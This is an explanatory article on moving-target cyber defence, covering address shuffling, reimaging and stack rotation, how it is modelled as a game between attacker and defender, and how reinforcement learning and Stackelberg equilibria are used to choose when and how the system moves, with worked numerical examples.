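# Moving-target defence as a game between attacker and defender, and how reinforcement learning solves it

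## What moving-target defence is and what the defender must decide

Moving-target defence (MTD) protects a computer system by repeatedly changing its configuration, such as its network addresses or the software it runs, so that what an attacker has learned about it goes out of date. The *moving target defense* entry from NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines it as controlled change across several dimensions of a system, meant to make attackers less certain, shorten the time they have to act and make their probing take more effort.

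Every change has some drawback for the defender, and a patient attacker can look for patterns in the changes. Choosing when and how to move is therefore a contest in which each side reacts to the other, which mathematicians call a game. Researchers have modelled and solved these games for more than a decade, and many now use reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error.

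### What an attacker gains when nothing changes

An attack usually begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker scans for machines, works out what software they run and looks up its known weaknesses. *Towards a Theory of Moving Target Defense* (Zhuang, DeLoach and Ou, 2014) describes time as the attacker's advantage at this stage. Monitoring, patching and reconfiguring take a lot of work, so administrators tend to leave a working system alone. The attacker can take time to study it, choose when to strike, and then keep a back door open for a long while.

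*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly this advantage builds up. In an emulated network of a water-treatment test plant, with seven live devices among 32 possible addresses, an attacker sent two probes a second for half an hour. When the addresses never changed, the attacker found all seven devices in 12.4 seconds and sent every later probe to a device already known to be live, so 99.5 percent of the 3,600 probes hit something. The hit rate fell to 35.2 percent when the defender reshuffled the addresses every 60 seconds, and to 14.8 percent under the paper's own, more careful scheme.

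### Three ways to move

Changing addresses is the classic technique. Each machine keeps its real address private and shows the network a temporary one, which the defender replaces from time to time. This is fairly easy in networks with a central controller (software-defined networks, or SDN), because one program can rewrite the forwarding rules everywhere. *Moving Target Defense in SDN-enabled EV Charging Network* (2026) randomises the addresses of real electric-vehicle chargers so that earlier scans become useless. The same controller can also change the routes that traffic takes. *MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026) shifts the paths of a small emulated company network every 10, 20 or 30 seconds.

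Changing addresses does little about an intruder who is already inside a machine. The defender can remove whatever the intruder left behind by reinstalling the server, which means wiping it and restoring it from a clean copy. Li, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense*, account for this in their model with an update penalty for the defender at every move, even when the system keeps the same configuration. Reinstalling also takes spare hardware. Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security*, discuss a scheme that rotates operating systems every 60 to 300 seconds, and estimate that intervals this short require at least two machines, so that one can serve users while the other is prepared.

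The third example rotates a web application's software stack, the layers of software it runs on. In *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) built an application that could run in Python or PHP, with a MySQL or PostgreSQL database, giving four configurations. An exploit written for MySQL fails whenever PostgreSQL is running. Few organisations would write the same application four times, so the team wrote a tool that converts one version into another.

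Researchers sort the many other techniques by the layer that changes. *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* (2026) lists five families: platforms (the hardware or operating system), runtime environments, program code, data encoding, and network properties. The most familiar runtime technique is address space layout randomisation, which puts the parts of a running program at unpredictable places in memory. The 2019 survey by Sengupta and Chowdhary's team also includes moving the defences themselves. A defender with too few intrusion detectors to cover a network can move them around so that attackers do not know which machines are monitored.

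### Configurations, timing and movement

The survey reduces all of these to three components, ⟨C, T, M⟩. C is the set of configurations the system can take. T is the timing function, which determines when the system switches. M is the movement function, which determines the next configuration from the history of past ones. The defender has to choose all three, and each choice adds overhead.

For the web application, C has four members because two languages combine with two databases. Larger sets are possible, but somebody must build and maintain every member, and some combinations do not work at all. Size alone also adds little protection. As *Moving Target Defense for Robust Monitoring of Electric Grid Transformers* (2020) points out, moving cannot help if a single attack cripples every configuration. This would happen if all four stacks shared a flawed library and the attacker had an exploit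 for it. Ideally, each attack works against only one member of the set, a property the paper calls differential immunity.

In choosing how often to move, the defender trades exposure to attack against switching costs. Li and colleagues model this trade-off simply. Suppose the system stays put for a period τ, and an attack launched at the start of that period takes time ξ to succeed. The attacker then controls the system for τ − ξ, or not at all if ξ is longer than τ. An attack that takes 40 minutes gives the attacker 20 minutes of control if the defender moves every hour and none if the defender moves every half hour. But moving every half hour incurs the switching cost twice as often, even when nobody is attacking.

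The defender could move only after an alarm. This saves moves, but it relies on detecting attacks, which is hard for web applications. Sengupta and Vadlamudi's team also warn that an attacker could set off alarms on purpose to push the system towards configurations that suit the attack. If the defender instead moves on a strictly regular schedule, the attacker learns when to probe. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues therefore lengthen or shorten each interval between moves at random by up to a quarter.

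M has to involve chance, because an attacker who watches a fixed rotation for long enough can predict it. The cost of a move depends on where the system is and where it goes. The web application's administrators scored the cost of each switch from 0 to 10. Changing only the language scored 2, changing only the database scored 5 or 6 because the data must be copied and restructured, and changing both scored 9 or 10.

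Moving-target defence can do much more harm on a physical plant. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues tried shuffling addresses at random intervals of 30 to 300 seconds, regardless of what the plant was doing. The network lost 15.3 percent of its packets, and the plant's error in following its set points was 44 times that of the undefended system. The defended plant left its safe operating range 18 times in 50 runs, while the undefended plant never did.

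### From a book to the first games

Some of these techniques are older than the name. The idea took shape as a research programme with *Moving Target Defense: Creating Asymmetric Uncertainty for Cyber Threats* (Jajodia, Ghosh and colleagues, 2011), a collected volume. In a chapter of the same book, *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight (2011) argued that the benefits are often much smaller than one would expect, and set out to identify where moving does and does not work.

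Three years later Zhuang and colleagues wrote that the field still had no standard definition of an MTD system and no measure of its effectiveness. They gave definitions and named three problems for the defender: which configuration to take next, which steps lead there, and when to take them. They also recorded a belief they often heard at workshops, that a more random system is safer. They offered this "entropy hypothesis" as something to test, and it is false in general. They measured randomness by entropy, H = −Σ p(s) log p(s), where p(s) is the probability that the system is in configuration s. Entropy is highest when all configurations are equally likely.

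An invented example shows why. A defender can run a server in setup A or setup B. The attacker has one exploit that works only on A and does damage of 10, and another that works only on B and does damage of 2, and must launch one without seeing which setup is live. If the defender chooses the setup by tossing a fair coin every hour, an attacker who knows this always aims at A and does damage of 5 on average. Running B all the time would have limited the damage to 2. The defender does best by running A one time in six and B the other five. Either exploit then does average damage of about 1.67, and the attacker gains nothing by knowing the odds. If the defender ran B more often than that, the attacker would do more damage by aiming at B because it is the likelier setup, and if less often, by aiming at A because that exploit does more damage when it works.

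Choosing uniformly was not the best strategy for the web application either. Sengupta and Vadlamudi's team assumed three kinds of attacker, took their exploits from a public database of known vulnerabilities, and let each attacker learn how likely the defender was to choose each configuration. Choosing uniformly among the four configurations gave the defender an average score of −5. The best mix scored −3.25 and used only the two PostgreSQL versions, half the time each, because the most powerful exploits were aimed at MySQL. This mix has one bit of entropy, compared with two for the uniform choice. Its average cost per move is also lower, at 1 point compared with 4.25 in the administrators' cost table.

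That saving was partly luck, as the authors admit. When they raised the cost of switching between the two PostgreSQL versions from 2 to 10 and gave switching costs enough weight, their method returned to the uniform draw. So the uniform draw can be the right choice, but the defender has to calculate whether it is.

Random rules have two further problems. Ballot et al. (2022), in *Reasoning about Moving Target Defense in Attack Modeling Formalisms*, note that consecutive configurations should differ as much as possible in what they expose, but independent draws do not ensure this. The probabilities also matter only while the attacker cannot tell which configuration was drawn. *ε-Indistinguishability In Moving Target Defense* considers an attacker who infers the live configuration from the system's response time.

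The right odds depend on what the attacker will do, and the attacker's choice depends on the odds, so researchers turned to game theory. Early models, from 2013 and 2014, treated the choice of software layers or operating systems as a game and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. Like the web-application study, other models assumed that the attacker eventually learns the odds, which leads to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the player who commits first uses their best strategy. Researchers separately studied two players fighting for control of a single server.

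### The words of games and learning

The web application's game has two players, the administrator and the attacker. A strategy is a player's plan of action, such as "always run Python on PostgreSQL". A payoff is a number that measures how well a player does; the administrator's might be the negative of the damage from an exploit. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each strategy, such as choosing each of the two PostgreSQL versions with probability one half.

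In a zero-sum game one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as when the only thing at stake is who controls a server. In a general-sum game the gain and the loss need not be equal. The web-application study is general-sum because the administrator loses points according to the harm an exploit does, while the attacker's score also counts how easy the exploit is to carry out. Bose, Paruchuri and Kumar (2024), in *A Factored MDP Approach to Moving Target Defense*, note that payoffs can also differ because the attack that would hurt the system most may not interest the attacker, who may not know about it.

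A defender moves many times, and each configuration it chooses determines the switching costs it faces next. Such a problem is usually described as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. Bose and colleagues take the current configuration as the state and the next configuration as the action. Their reward is a constant minus both the expected loss from attacks and the weighted switching cost. Often the defender sees only part of the state, which is called partial observation. For example, a stealthy intruder may already control the server without having triggered an alarm.

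The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a breach ten moves from now counts about a third as much as a breach now.

If the defender knew every probability and reward, ordinary optimisation would be enough. Sengupta and Kambhampati (2020), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Markov Games*, think it unrealistic to expect security experts to supply these numbers in advance, which is the argument for using reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning program tries moves, usually against a simulated attacker, receives a reward after each one, and gradually favours the moves that lead to higher rewards. It learns a policy, a rule that gives the action to take for each thing the player may observe.

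Many of these methods work through the Q-value. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. After each move the program corrects its estimate:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (best Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received and α is a step size between 0 and 1. Suppose the application moves from PHP on MySQL to Python on PostgreSQL, no attack succeeds, and the switch carries a penalty of 10, so r = −10. The old estimate for this move was −40, and the best Q-value in the new configuration is −20. With γ = 0.9 the bracket equals −10 − 18 + 40 = 12, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from −40 to −38.8. Over many thousands of moves, these small corrections produce a table that gives the best move from every configuration.

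A table works for four configurations, but seven devices can occupy 32 addresses in about 17 billion ways, too many for a program to visit them all. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that estimates Q-values and can generalise from situations it has met to similar ones it has not. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues compared the two approaches on their emulated plant. A Q-learning table that sorted each measurement into five coarse bins led to nine safety breaches in 50 runs, compared with six for a defence built on deep networks. This is weak evidence for deep networks, because the gap is small and the two schemes differed in more than the table. Neither scheme had a model of the plant to check its moves against.

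A more important limit of plain Q-learning here, whether it uses a table or a network, is that it assumes the attacker's behaviour stays fixed while the defender learns. Sengupta and Kambhampati found that policies learned on this assumption become a weakness, because an attacker who works out the policy can exploit it.

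## Describing the attacker and the defender as a game

A defender who wants a policy that works against an adapting attacker needs a model in which the attacker also makes choices. The model must specify the system's possible states, what each player can do and see, what each player wants, and how time passes. These modelling decisions affect which defence performs best and determine what the scores in a paper mean.

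A game in which the attacker and defender compete for control of a group of servers is a good example. Wellman and Prakash (2014) tried a version with three servers in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of an Adaptive Cyber-Defense Scenario*, and Prakash and Wellman (2015) introduced the game itself in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis for Moving Target Defense*. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2019) restated it with ten servers in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Moving Target Defense* so that they could solve it with deep reinforcement learning.

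### Servers, probes and reimages

The ten-server version of the game lasts 1,000 steps. The state of each server consists of who controls it, whether it is online, and how many times the attacker has probed it since the defender last reinstalled it. The defender controls all ten servers at the start. In each step, each player may act on one server or do nothing.

The attacker's only action is a probe, an attempt to break in that also yields some knowledge when it fails. If the attacker has already probed a server ρ times since its last reinstallation, the next probe takes control of it with probability

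1 − exp(−0.05 × (ρ + 1))

The first probe succeeds about 5 percent of the time, and the tenth succeeds 39 percent of the time if the first nine have failed. The chance that at least one probe works grows faster. The first five all fail with probability exp(−0.05 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)) = exp(−0.75), or about 0.47, so the attacker has a 53 percent chance of taking the server within five probes. Within ten probes the chance is 94 percent, and on average the attacker needs between five and six.

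The defender's only action is to reimage (reinstall) a server. The server goes offline for seven steps and comes back under the defender's control, with ρ reset to zero. A reimage stands for any change that makes the attacker's knowledge useless, and the defender does not choose from a list of configurations. Wellman and Prakash give a new random memory layout as one example of such a change. They deliberately made the success rate rise with each probe because, as Evans and colleagues had pointed out, moving helps only against attacks that advance in stages. If every probe had the same 5 percent chance of success, reimaging a server the attacker had not yet taken would do nothing to protect it.

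Reimaging takes a server offline for seven steps, which limits how often the defender can do it. A defender who reimages one server every four steps has 7/4, or 1.75, servers offline on average and reimages each server about once every 40 steps. An attacker who probes at every step and spreads the probes evenly makes about four probes on each server between reimagings, enough for a 39 percent chance of taking it over.

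### What each side can see

The defender sees probes but cannot tell whether one has succeeded. A parameter gives the chance that the defender misses a probe, and Eghtesad and colleagues set it to zero in their main experiments. The defender always knows which servers are online. The attacker knows which servers it controls and notices at once when a reimage takes one back. If the defender reimages a server the attacker does not control, the attacker finds out only by probing it again, and until then may be counting on progress that the reimage erased.

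How the defender should interpret probes depends on how the attacker behaves. Suppose the defender has just seen a fifth probe on a server. If the attacker never probes a server it already holds, the first four must have failed, and the chance that the fifth succeeded is 1 − exp(−0.25), or 22 percent. If the attacker keeps probing captured servers to hide its success, the chance that it now holds the server is 53 percent. One of the simple defence rules in the experiments of Eghtesad and colleagues assumes that the attacker never probes a server it holds. Wellman and Prakash included an attacker who occasionally probes captured servers, so that the defender cannot infer a takeover when the probes stop.

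If a server has had few probes, the attacker may have neglected it, or may have captured it early and moved on. A defender who remembered the whole history could judge this best, but there are far too many possible histories for a learning program to handle. Eghtesad and colleagues instead let the defender also observe the time since each server's last probe and the time since its last reimage. The attacker observes the time since its own last probe of each server, because the defender has probably reimaged a server that the attacker hasn't probed for a long time.

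### Goals and payoffs

Each player's score in a step depends on a weight w, which is 0 or 1 in the cases the researchers study:

score = w × f(own servers ÷ 10) + (1 − w) × f((own servers + offline servers) ÷ 10)

With w = 1, only online servers under the player's control count, while with w = 0, offline servers count as well. A defender with w = 1 cares about availability, and one with w = 0 cares about confidentiality, since a server that is switched off can't leak data. An attacker with w = 1 wants control, and one with w = 0 is content to disrupt, since an offline server can't serve its users. Pairing the two kinds of defender with the two kinds of attacker gives four combinations.

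| Attacker's goal / defender's goal | Attacker's w | Defender's w | Who benefits from an offline server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control / availability | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Control / confidentiality | 1 | 0 | The defender |
| Disrupt / availability | 0 | 1 | The attacker |
| Disrupt / confidentiality | 0 | 0 | Both |

The outcome depends heavily on the two players' goals. When the attacker wants control and the defender wants confidentiality, reimaging a server doesn't lower the defender's score, and in all four such settings that Eghtesad and colleagues solved, the attacker scored the same as if it had never attacked. They consider disrupt/availability, where reimaging helps the attacker, the most interesting case and use it for most of their experiments.

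The function f is S-shaped. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off, and in the main experiments the steepest point lies at 0.2, or two servers out of ten. As printed in the 2019 paper, f(x) = 1/exp(−5(x − 0.2)), which is not S-shaped and would give a defender who holds everything about 54.6 points a step. A "1 +" seems to have dropped out of the denominator. With it restored,

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5(x − 0.2)))

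so f(0) = 0.2689 and f(1) = 0.9820. The discount factor is 0.99, and a constant reward at every step then adds up to about 100 times that reward. The totals should therefore be 26.89 for an attacker who holds nothing and does nothing, and 98.20 for a defender who holds everything, and these are the figures in the paper's results. The corrected formula also fits when the steepest point moves. At 0.5 it predicts 7.59 and 92.41, and at 0.8 it predicts 1.80 and 73.10, and all four numbers appear in the results.

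The attacker controlled no servers in the case where its payoff was 26.89, so a payoff can't be read as the percentage of servers a player controlled. In one pairing, the attacker probes at every step and the defender never reimages. By the probe formula, the attacker should control all ten servers after about 56 steps and then keep them for more than 900. The defender still scores 47.69, partly because f never falls below 0.27 and partly because discounting gives much of the weight to the early steps, when the defender still had servers. A defender who steadily held six of the ten servers would score about 88, which is close to the equilibrium payoffs for the main experiments.

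Scores cannot be compared across settings either. A defender who controls every server scores 98.20 in one setting and 73.10 in another with identical servers, because the researchers moved the steep part of the curve.

The shape of f also makes the game general-sum. When each player holds five servers, both score 0.82 a step, and their combined score is higher than when the defender holds all ten. Each probe takes 0.2 off the attacker's score, while a reimage has no fixed penalty and lowers the defender's score only while the server is down. For a defender who holds all ten servers and cares about availability, that loss is about 0.011 a step, or 0.08 over seven steps. In the disrupt/availability game, the same reimage adds about 0.76 to the attacker's score. An attacker who never probes scores 46.03 against a defender who reimages a random server every four steps, compared with 26.89 against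 one who never reimages.

In the three-server version by Wellman and Prakash, a reimage has an explicit cost of 0.3 or 0.6 per unit of downtime, for a total of 2.1 or 4.2, and a probe also costs 0.2. A reimage therefore costs at least ten times as much as a probe, whereas in the later version it costs less than half as much. A policy computed for one version could be badly wrong for the other, even though both describe the same kind of contest.

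### When to move

In the server-control game, the players decide at every step whether to act and on which server. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) is a simpler game that isolates the timing. Two players compete for a single resource, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a whole network. Either player can take it at any moment for a fixed cost, and the takeover always succeeds. Neither sees the other's moves, and a player finds out whether the resource had changed hands only by moving. Each player's benefit is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving.

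Suppose both players move at regular intervals from a random starting point, the defender every d units of time and the attacker every a units, with d no longer than a. In any gap between two defender moves, the attacker moves with probability d/a, and on average does so halfway through. The attacker therefore holds the resource for a share d/(2a) of the time. With a cost of 1 for the defender and 1.5 for the attacker, the benefits are

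defender: 1 − d/(2a) − 1/d

attacker: d/(2a) − 1.5/a

At the Nash equilibrium, the defender moves every 3 units of time and the attacker every 4.5. The attacker then holds the resource a third of the time, but its moves cost as much as that control is worth, so its benefit is zero. The defender's benefit is one third. In this version of the game, the player with the higher move cost always has zero benefit at equilibrium, so van Dijk and colleagues recommend keeping move costs low, for instance by running servers as virtual machines that take little effort to rebuild.

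The defender can do better than that by moving faster. If the defender moves every 2.9 units, the attacker gains at most 1.45 units of control on average from a move that costs 1.5, so it does best to give up. The defender then keeps the resource all the time and has a benefit of about 0.66, twice the equilibrium value. This works only if the defender can commit to the pace. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because once the attacker has left, the defender would rather stop moving, and then the attacker would come back. In *Evaluating Moving Target Defense with PLADD*, Jones, Outkin and colleagues (2015) extended FlipIt with features of moving-target defence and proved that their game also has a strategy that drives out a rational attacker.

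Regular intervals work well for the defender only when the attacker gets no feedback. Van Dijk and colleagues proved that, against such an attacker, evenly spaced moves beat any schedule that moves equally often but draws each gap at random from a continuous distribution. An attacker who learns when the defender last moved can strike just after each regular move and keep control most of the time. The defender can prevent this by drawing the gaps from an exponential distribution, because the time since the last move then doesn't help predict the next one. Against this schedule, the attacker can do no better than move at regular intervals. The exponential schedule is not the best available, since the defender got a higher benefit in their experiments when a fixed wait was added before each random one.

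In the server-control game, as in FlipIt, the defender does not know who is in control. Wellman and Prakash point out that a FlipIt attack succeeds in one move, so there is no partial progress for a reimage to erase. In their game, unlike in FlipIt, there are several servers whose values depend on one another, and the attacker sees more than the defender. These additions make the game more realistic but rule out closed-form solutions, so researchers use simulation and learning instead.

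### Learning the timing

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Moving Target Defense Temporal Decision-Making Approach* (Sun, Fei and colleagues, 2025) presents a Stackelberg-FlipIt game, which keeps FlipIt's contest for control and lets both players learn when to act. The contested resource is the system's attack surface, meaning everything in it that an attacker could exploit. The network's state consists of the attack frequency, the system load and how long the real addresses have been exposed, each with a threshold. The network is "fragile" when only attack frequency is above its threshold, and the attacker has taken control when all three are. In each step the defender acts before the attacker, so the defender is a leader in the sense of going first.

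Only the defender knows the thresholds, so the attacker has to learn them by trial and error. The defender estimates how much the attacker has learned and uses that estimate to decide when to trigger a move, aiming to act before the attacker knows how much activity the defender will tolerate. Sun and colleagues call these estimates belief factors. The defender's reward is a weighted sum of security (0.6), performance (0.2) and cost (0.2), plus a term for errors in these estimates. The security part is the share of time the defender is in control, as in FlipIt.

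Both players learn with the WoLF-PHC algorithm ("Win or Learn Fast Policy Hill-Climbing"). Each player gradually shifts probability towards actions that bring higher rewards, in small steps while it is doing better than its own past average and in larger steps while it is doing worse. Sun and colleagues describe the rule this way, but the step sizes they recommend reverse it, with 0.1 to 0.5 for a player doing better than its average and 0.01 to 0.1 for one doing worse. It is unclear which version produced the results.

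They tested the method on address changing in a virtual network of 400 hosts in 20 subnets. Between 50 and 200 scanning machines searched for hosts, and each host they found joined the search. With no defence, the scanners found nearly every host within about 100 to 300 seconds. With the learned timing, more than half the hosts were still undiscovered at the end, whatever the number of scanners. SEHT, one of the three older methods they compared it with, also slowed the scanners considerably and used a similar amount of network capacity. The main advantage of the learned timing was that it needed the fewest address changes of all the methods at each level of host survival.

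The scanners in this test never check the same address twice. Sun and colleagues argue that a cautious attacker would behave this way, but the rule favours a defence that changes addresses, because a host that moves to an address the scanners have already checked is safe from then on. Some of the hosts' survival may therefore come from this rule, and an attacker who rechecked old addresses would be a harder test.

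### Costs that depend on the old and the new configuration

Every reimage in the server-control game takes seven steps, but in the web-application study the cost varied from switch to switch. Sengupta and colleagues therefore averaged the cost over all possible switches, weighting each by its probability. If the defender draws configuration i with probability x(i) at each move, regardless of what is running, a switch from i to j happens with probability x(i) × x(j). The average cost is then the sum of x(i) × x(j) × K(i, j) over all pairs, where K(i, j) is the cost of switching from i to j.

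Li and colleagues objected that a defender who knows the current configuration should use that knowledge. In their model the defender chooses a separate set of probabilities for each current configuration, along with how long to wait before the next move. They used the web application's four software stacks and the version of its cost table in which switching between Python and PHP on PostgreSQL has a high cost. They added 2 points to every entry for cleaning the system, so that switch costs 12 and staying in place costs 2.

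A defender who tosses a coin between the two PostgreSQL versions each period loses 7 per period on average. One who keeps the current version nine times in ten loses only 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3, and still spends half the time in each version over the long run. But Li and colleagues assume the worst case, that the attacker always learns the previous period's configuration, as does an earlier model by two of the same researchers, *Optimal Timing of Moving Target Defense* (2019). Such an attacker would guess the second defender's current version correctly nine times in ten. The system's protection therefore depends on how uncertain the next move is given the last one, and that uncertainty can be almost gone even when the defender spends equal time in each version.

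Li and colleagues then varied how heavily switching costs count against losses from attacks. With the time between moves fixed, a light weight led to nearly the same half-and-half mix from every starting configuration. At weights between 0.4 and 1.6, their method picked PHP on PostgreSQL as a configuration the system never leaves once it arrives, although the defender still incurs a cleaning cost there every period. The defender may also reach a lower-cost configuration indirectly. Switching directly from PHP on MySQL to Python on PostgreSQL costs 12, while going through Python on MySQL costs 4 + 7 = 11, and at high weights the computed policy takes the second route. A defender who chooses each configuration independently of the current one cannot do either of these things, and had higher costs. The gap narrowed when Li and colleagues raised the cleaning cost, because staying put then saved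 less.

The best moving-target defence can therefore be one that stops moving. That result depends heavily on the weight that balances attack losses against switching costs, and no measurement determines this weight. The losses come from scores in a public vulnerability database and the costs from a separate table, with no common unit. The timing results have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues let the defender wait between 0.1 and 2.6 units of time before moving, but once the weight exceeded 0.3, their method and both of its competitors always set the wait to the maximum.

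Switching costs also make it harder for a defender to learn from experience. Viswanathan, Bose and Paruchuri (2023), in *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs*, assume that the defender can measure these costs while testing the system but knows nothing about the attacker's payoffs. Without switching costs, standard learning methods guarantee that the total shortfall against the best single configuration over T rounds grows no faster than about the square root of T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

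That comparison makes little sense when moves cost money and the attacker reacts to past moves, because an attacker facing a system that never moved would have behaved differently. Viswanathan and colleagues cite a proof that, once the comparison allows for this, no method can guarantee a total shortfall that grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per round may never shrink. They still expect the standard methods to do well in practice, and they judge their own by experiment.

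### A contrast from industrial control

*Dynamical low-rank equilibrium computation for stochastic games* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies long, stealthy intrusions into industrial control systems such as power grids. The state is a list of physical quantities that change continuously, such as the voltage at each of 1,000 points in a network. In the test system, the defender sets five numbers between 0 and 1, each controlling how strongly to reconfigure one part of the plant, rather than picking a configuration or a server. The attacker sets the strength of the intrusion at each of three entry points. Both players choose at the same time, and both see the full state.

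The game is zero-sum, which is a strong assumption when moving takes effort, because the attacker then gains from any effort the defender spends. The test system's reward, as printed, also counts the attacker's own effort as a loss for the defender, so the attacker gains simply by attacking harder. In the server-control game, each probe instead lowers the attacker's reward by 0.2.

In return, Tian and colleagues can handle far larger systems. They estimate the value of each state with a neural network, which needs about a million parameters for a system with 1,000 state variables. Most of those parameters are unnecessary because the players influence the plant through only a few channels. Replacing the network's main weight matrix with a product of much narrower matrices removed about 94 percent of the parameters and reduced the defender's utility by 2.3 percent. The method needs more arithmetic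 than the ordinary one at 100 variables and becomes worthwhile only at around 500. At 2,000 it needs about 12 times less arithmetic, although the measured running time is only about four times shorter.

Tian and colleagues acknowledge that simultaneous moves and a fully visible state are idealisations, because real intrusions happen in sequence and each side knows things the other does not. Assuming a fully visible state removes the defender's main difficulty in the server-control game, where a server that has gone quiet may be safe or may already be under the attacker's control.

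## Choosing between Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

A game model specifies each player's actions and payoffs, but the defender's best strategy also depends on how the attacker chooses. Some attackers run the same exploits whatever the defence does. Others adapt, and may or may not know how often the defender uses each configuration. Researchers disagree about which attacker to assume, and a small invented game shows how much the assumption matters.

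### A server with two configurations

A defender runs a server in configuration A or B and chooses again in every period. The attacker launches one exploit per period without seeing which configuration is live. Exploit a works only on A, and exploit b only on B. The table gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second, and leaves out switching costs.

| | Exploit a | Exploit b |
|---|---|---|
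| Configuration A | −10, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Configuration B | 0, 0 | −4, 8 |

Exploit a does more damage, but exploit b earns the attacker more. This could happen if the flaw in A let an intruder wipe records and the flaw in B let an intruder copy something to sell. A defender who always runs A loses 10 per period once the attacker notices, and one who always runs B loses 4.

Suppose first that the attacker cannot learn the defender's probabilities. The defender runs A with probability p, and the attacker uses exploit a with probability q. The attacker earns 4p on average from a and 8(1 − p) from b, which are equal at p = 2/3. The defender loses 10q on average when running A and 4(1 − q) when running B, which are equal at q = 2/7. At these probabilities neither player gains by changing strategy alone, so they form a Nash equilibrium, the only one in this game. The defender's expected loss is 20/7,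 or about 2.86, per period.

Now suppose the defender fixes its odds in advance and the attacker learns them, perhaps by watching for months. The defender is then the leader in a Stackelberg game, and the attacker, as follower, picks whichever exploit has the higher expected payoff.

| Share of time on A | Attacker's gain from a | Attacker's gain from b | Attacker uses | Defender loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
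| 0 | 0 | 8 | b | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | b | 2 |
| 0.66 | 2.64 | 2.72 | b | 1.36 |
| 2/3 | 2.67 | 2.67 | either | 1.33 or 6.67 |
| 0.68 | 2.72 | 2.56 | a | 6.80 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | a | 10 |

If the defender runs A slightly less than two-thirds of the time, the attacker chooses exploit b, which fails on A. The defender's loss falls to about 1.33, less than half of the Nash figure. As with the faster pace in FlipIt, this works only if the defender can commit to these odds and the attacker can see them and trusts the defender to keep to them. Otherwise the defender would be tempted to run A all the time, and an attacker who expected that would go back to a.

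Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) proved in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that this advantage is general. A leader who commits to its best mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, or in any correlated equilibrium, where a mediator privately recommends a move to each player. The result assumes that the leader knows the follower's payoffs and that the follower responds optimally.

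### What happens at a tie

At exactly two-thirds, both exploits give the attacker a payoff of 2.67, but the defender loses 1.33 if the attacker uses b and 6.67 if it uses a. Game theorists have two definitions of equilibrium for such ties. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium (SSE), the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and the leader chooses the best commitment on that basis. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower breaks ties against the leader.

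The defender can get almost the same result as in the strong version even if the attacker doesn't break ties in its favour. At 0.66 the attacker strictly prefers b and the defender loses 1.36, and at 0.666 the loss is 1.336. The defender can get as close to 1.33 as it likes, but it can't reach it if the attacker breaks ties against it, so this game has no weak equilibrium. Sengupta and Kambhampati chose the strong version partly because an SSE always exists. Every SSE of a game also gives the defender the same value.

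A defender who runs A exactly two-thirds of the time and trusts the attacker to break the tie by choosing b is taking a risk. De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti (2018) note in *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* that a leader who wrongly assumes ties will be broken in its favour can lose an arbitrarily large amount of utility.

Shifting the odds also does not remove every tie. If two exploits give the attacker the same payoff on every configuration but harm the defender differently, the attacker is indifferent between them whatever the odds. Such ties are rare when payoffs are arbitrary numbers, but plausible when payoffs come from rounded severity scores. A later paper, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010), works out the leader's possible payoffs for games with such ties too.

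An error in the defender's estimate of the attacker's payoffs has the same effect as a bad tie-break. If exploit a is worth 5 to the attacker instead of 4, the tipping point falls from 66.7 to 61.5 percent. A defender who runs A 66 percent of the time then faces exploit a and loses 6.6. Running A only 60 percent of the time loses 1.6 instead of 1.36 when the estimate is right, but it keeps the attacker on b as long as a is worth less than 5.33. A cautious defender should therefore stay well below the tipping point, because running A too often loses far more than running it slightly too rarely.

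### Computing the best commitment

Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 how to find the best commitment in a one-shot game with one type of attacker. For each exploit, the defender finds the odds that minimise its loss among all odds that make that exploit the attacker's best choice. Each problem is a linear program, which optimises a linear formula under linear constraints. The defender then commits to the odds that gave the lowest loss.

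The two-configuration game needs two linear programs:

- Exploit a: minimise 10p, subject to 4p ≥ 8(1 − p). The answer is p = 2/3, with a loss of 6.67.
- Exploit b: minimise 4(1 − p), subject to 8(1 − p) ≥ 4p. The answer is p = 2/3, with a loss of 1.33.

The second is better, so the defender commits to p = 2/3. The method produces the strong equilibrium automatically, because each program only requires its exploit to be at least as good as the others.

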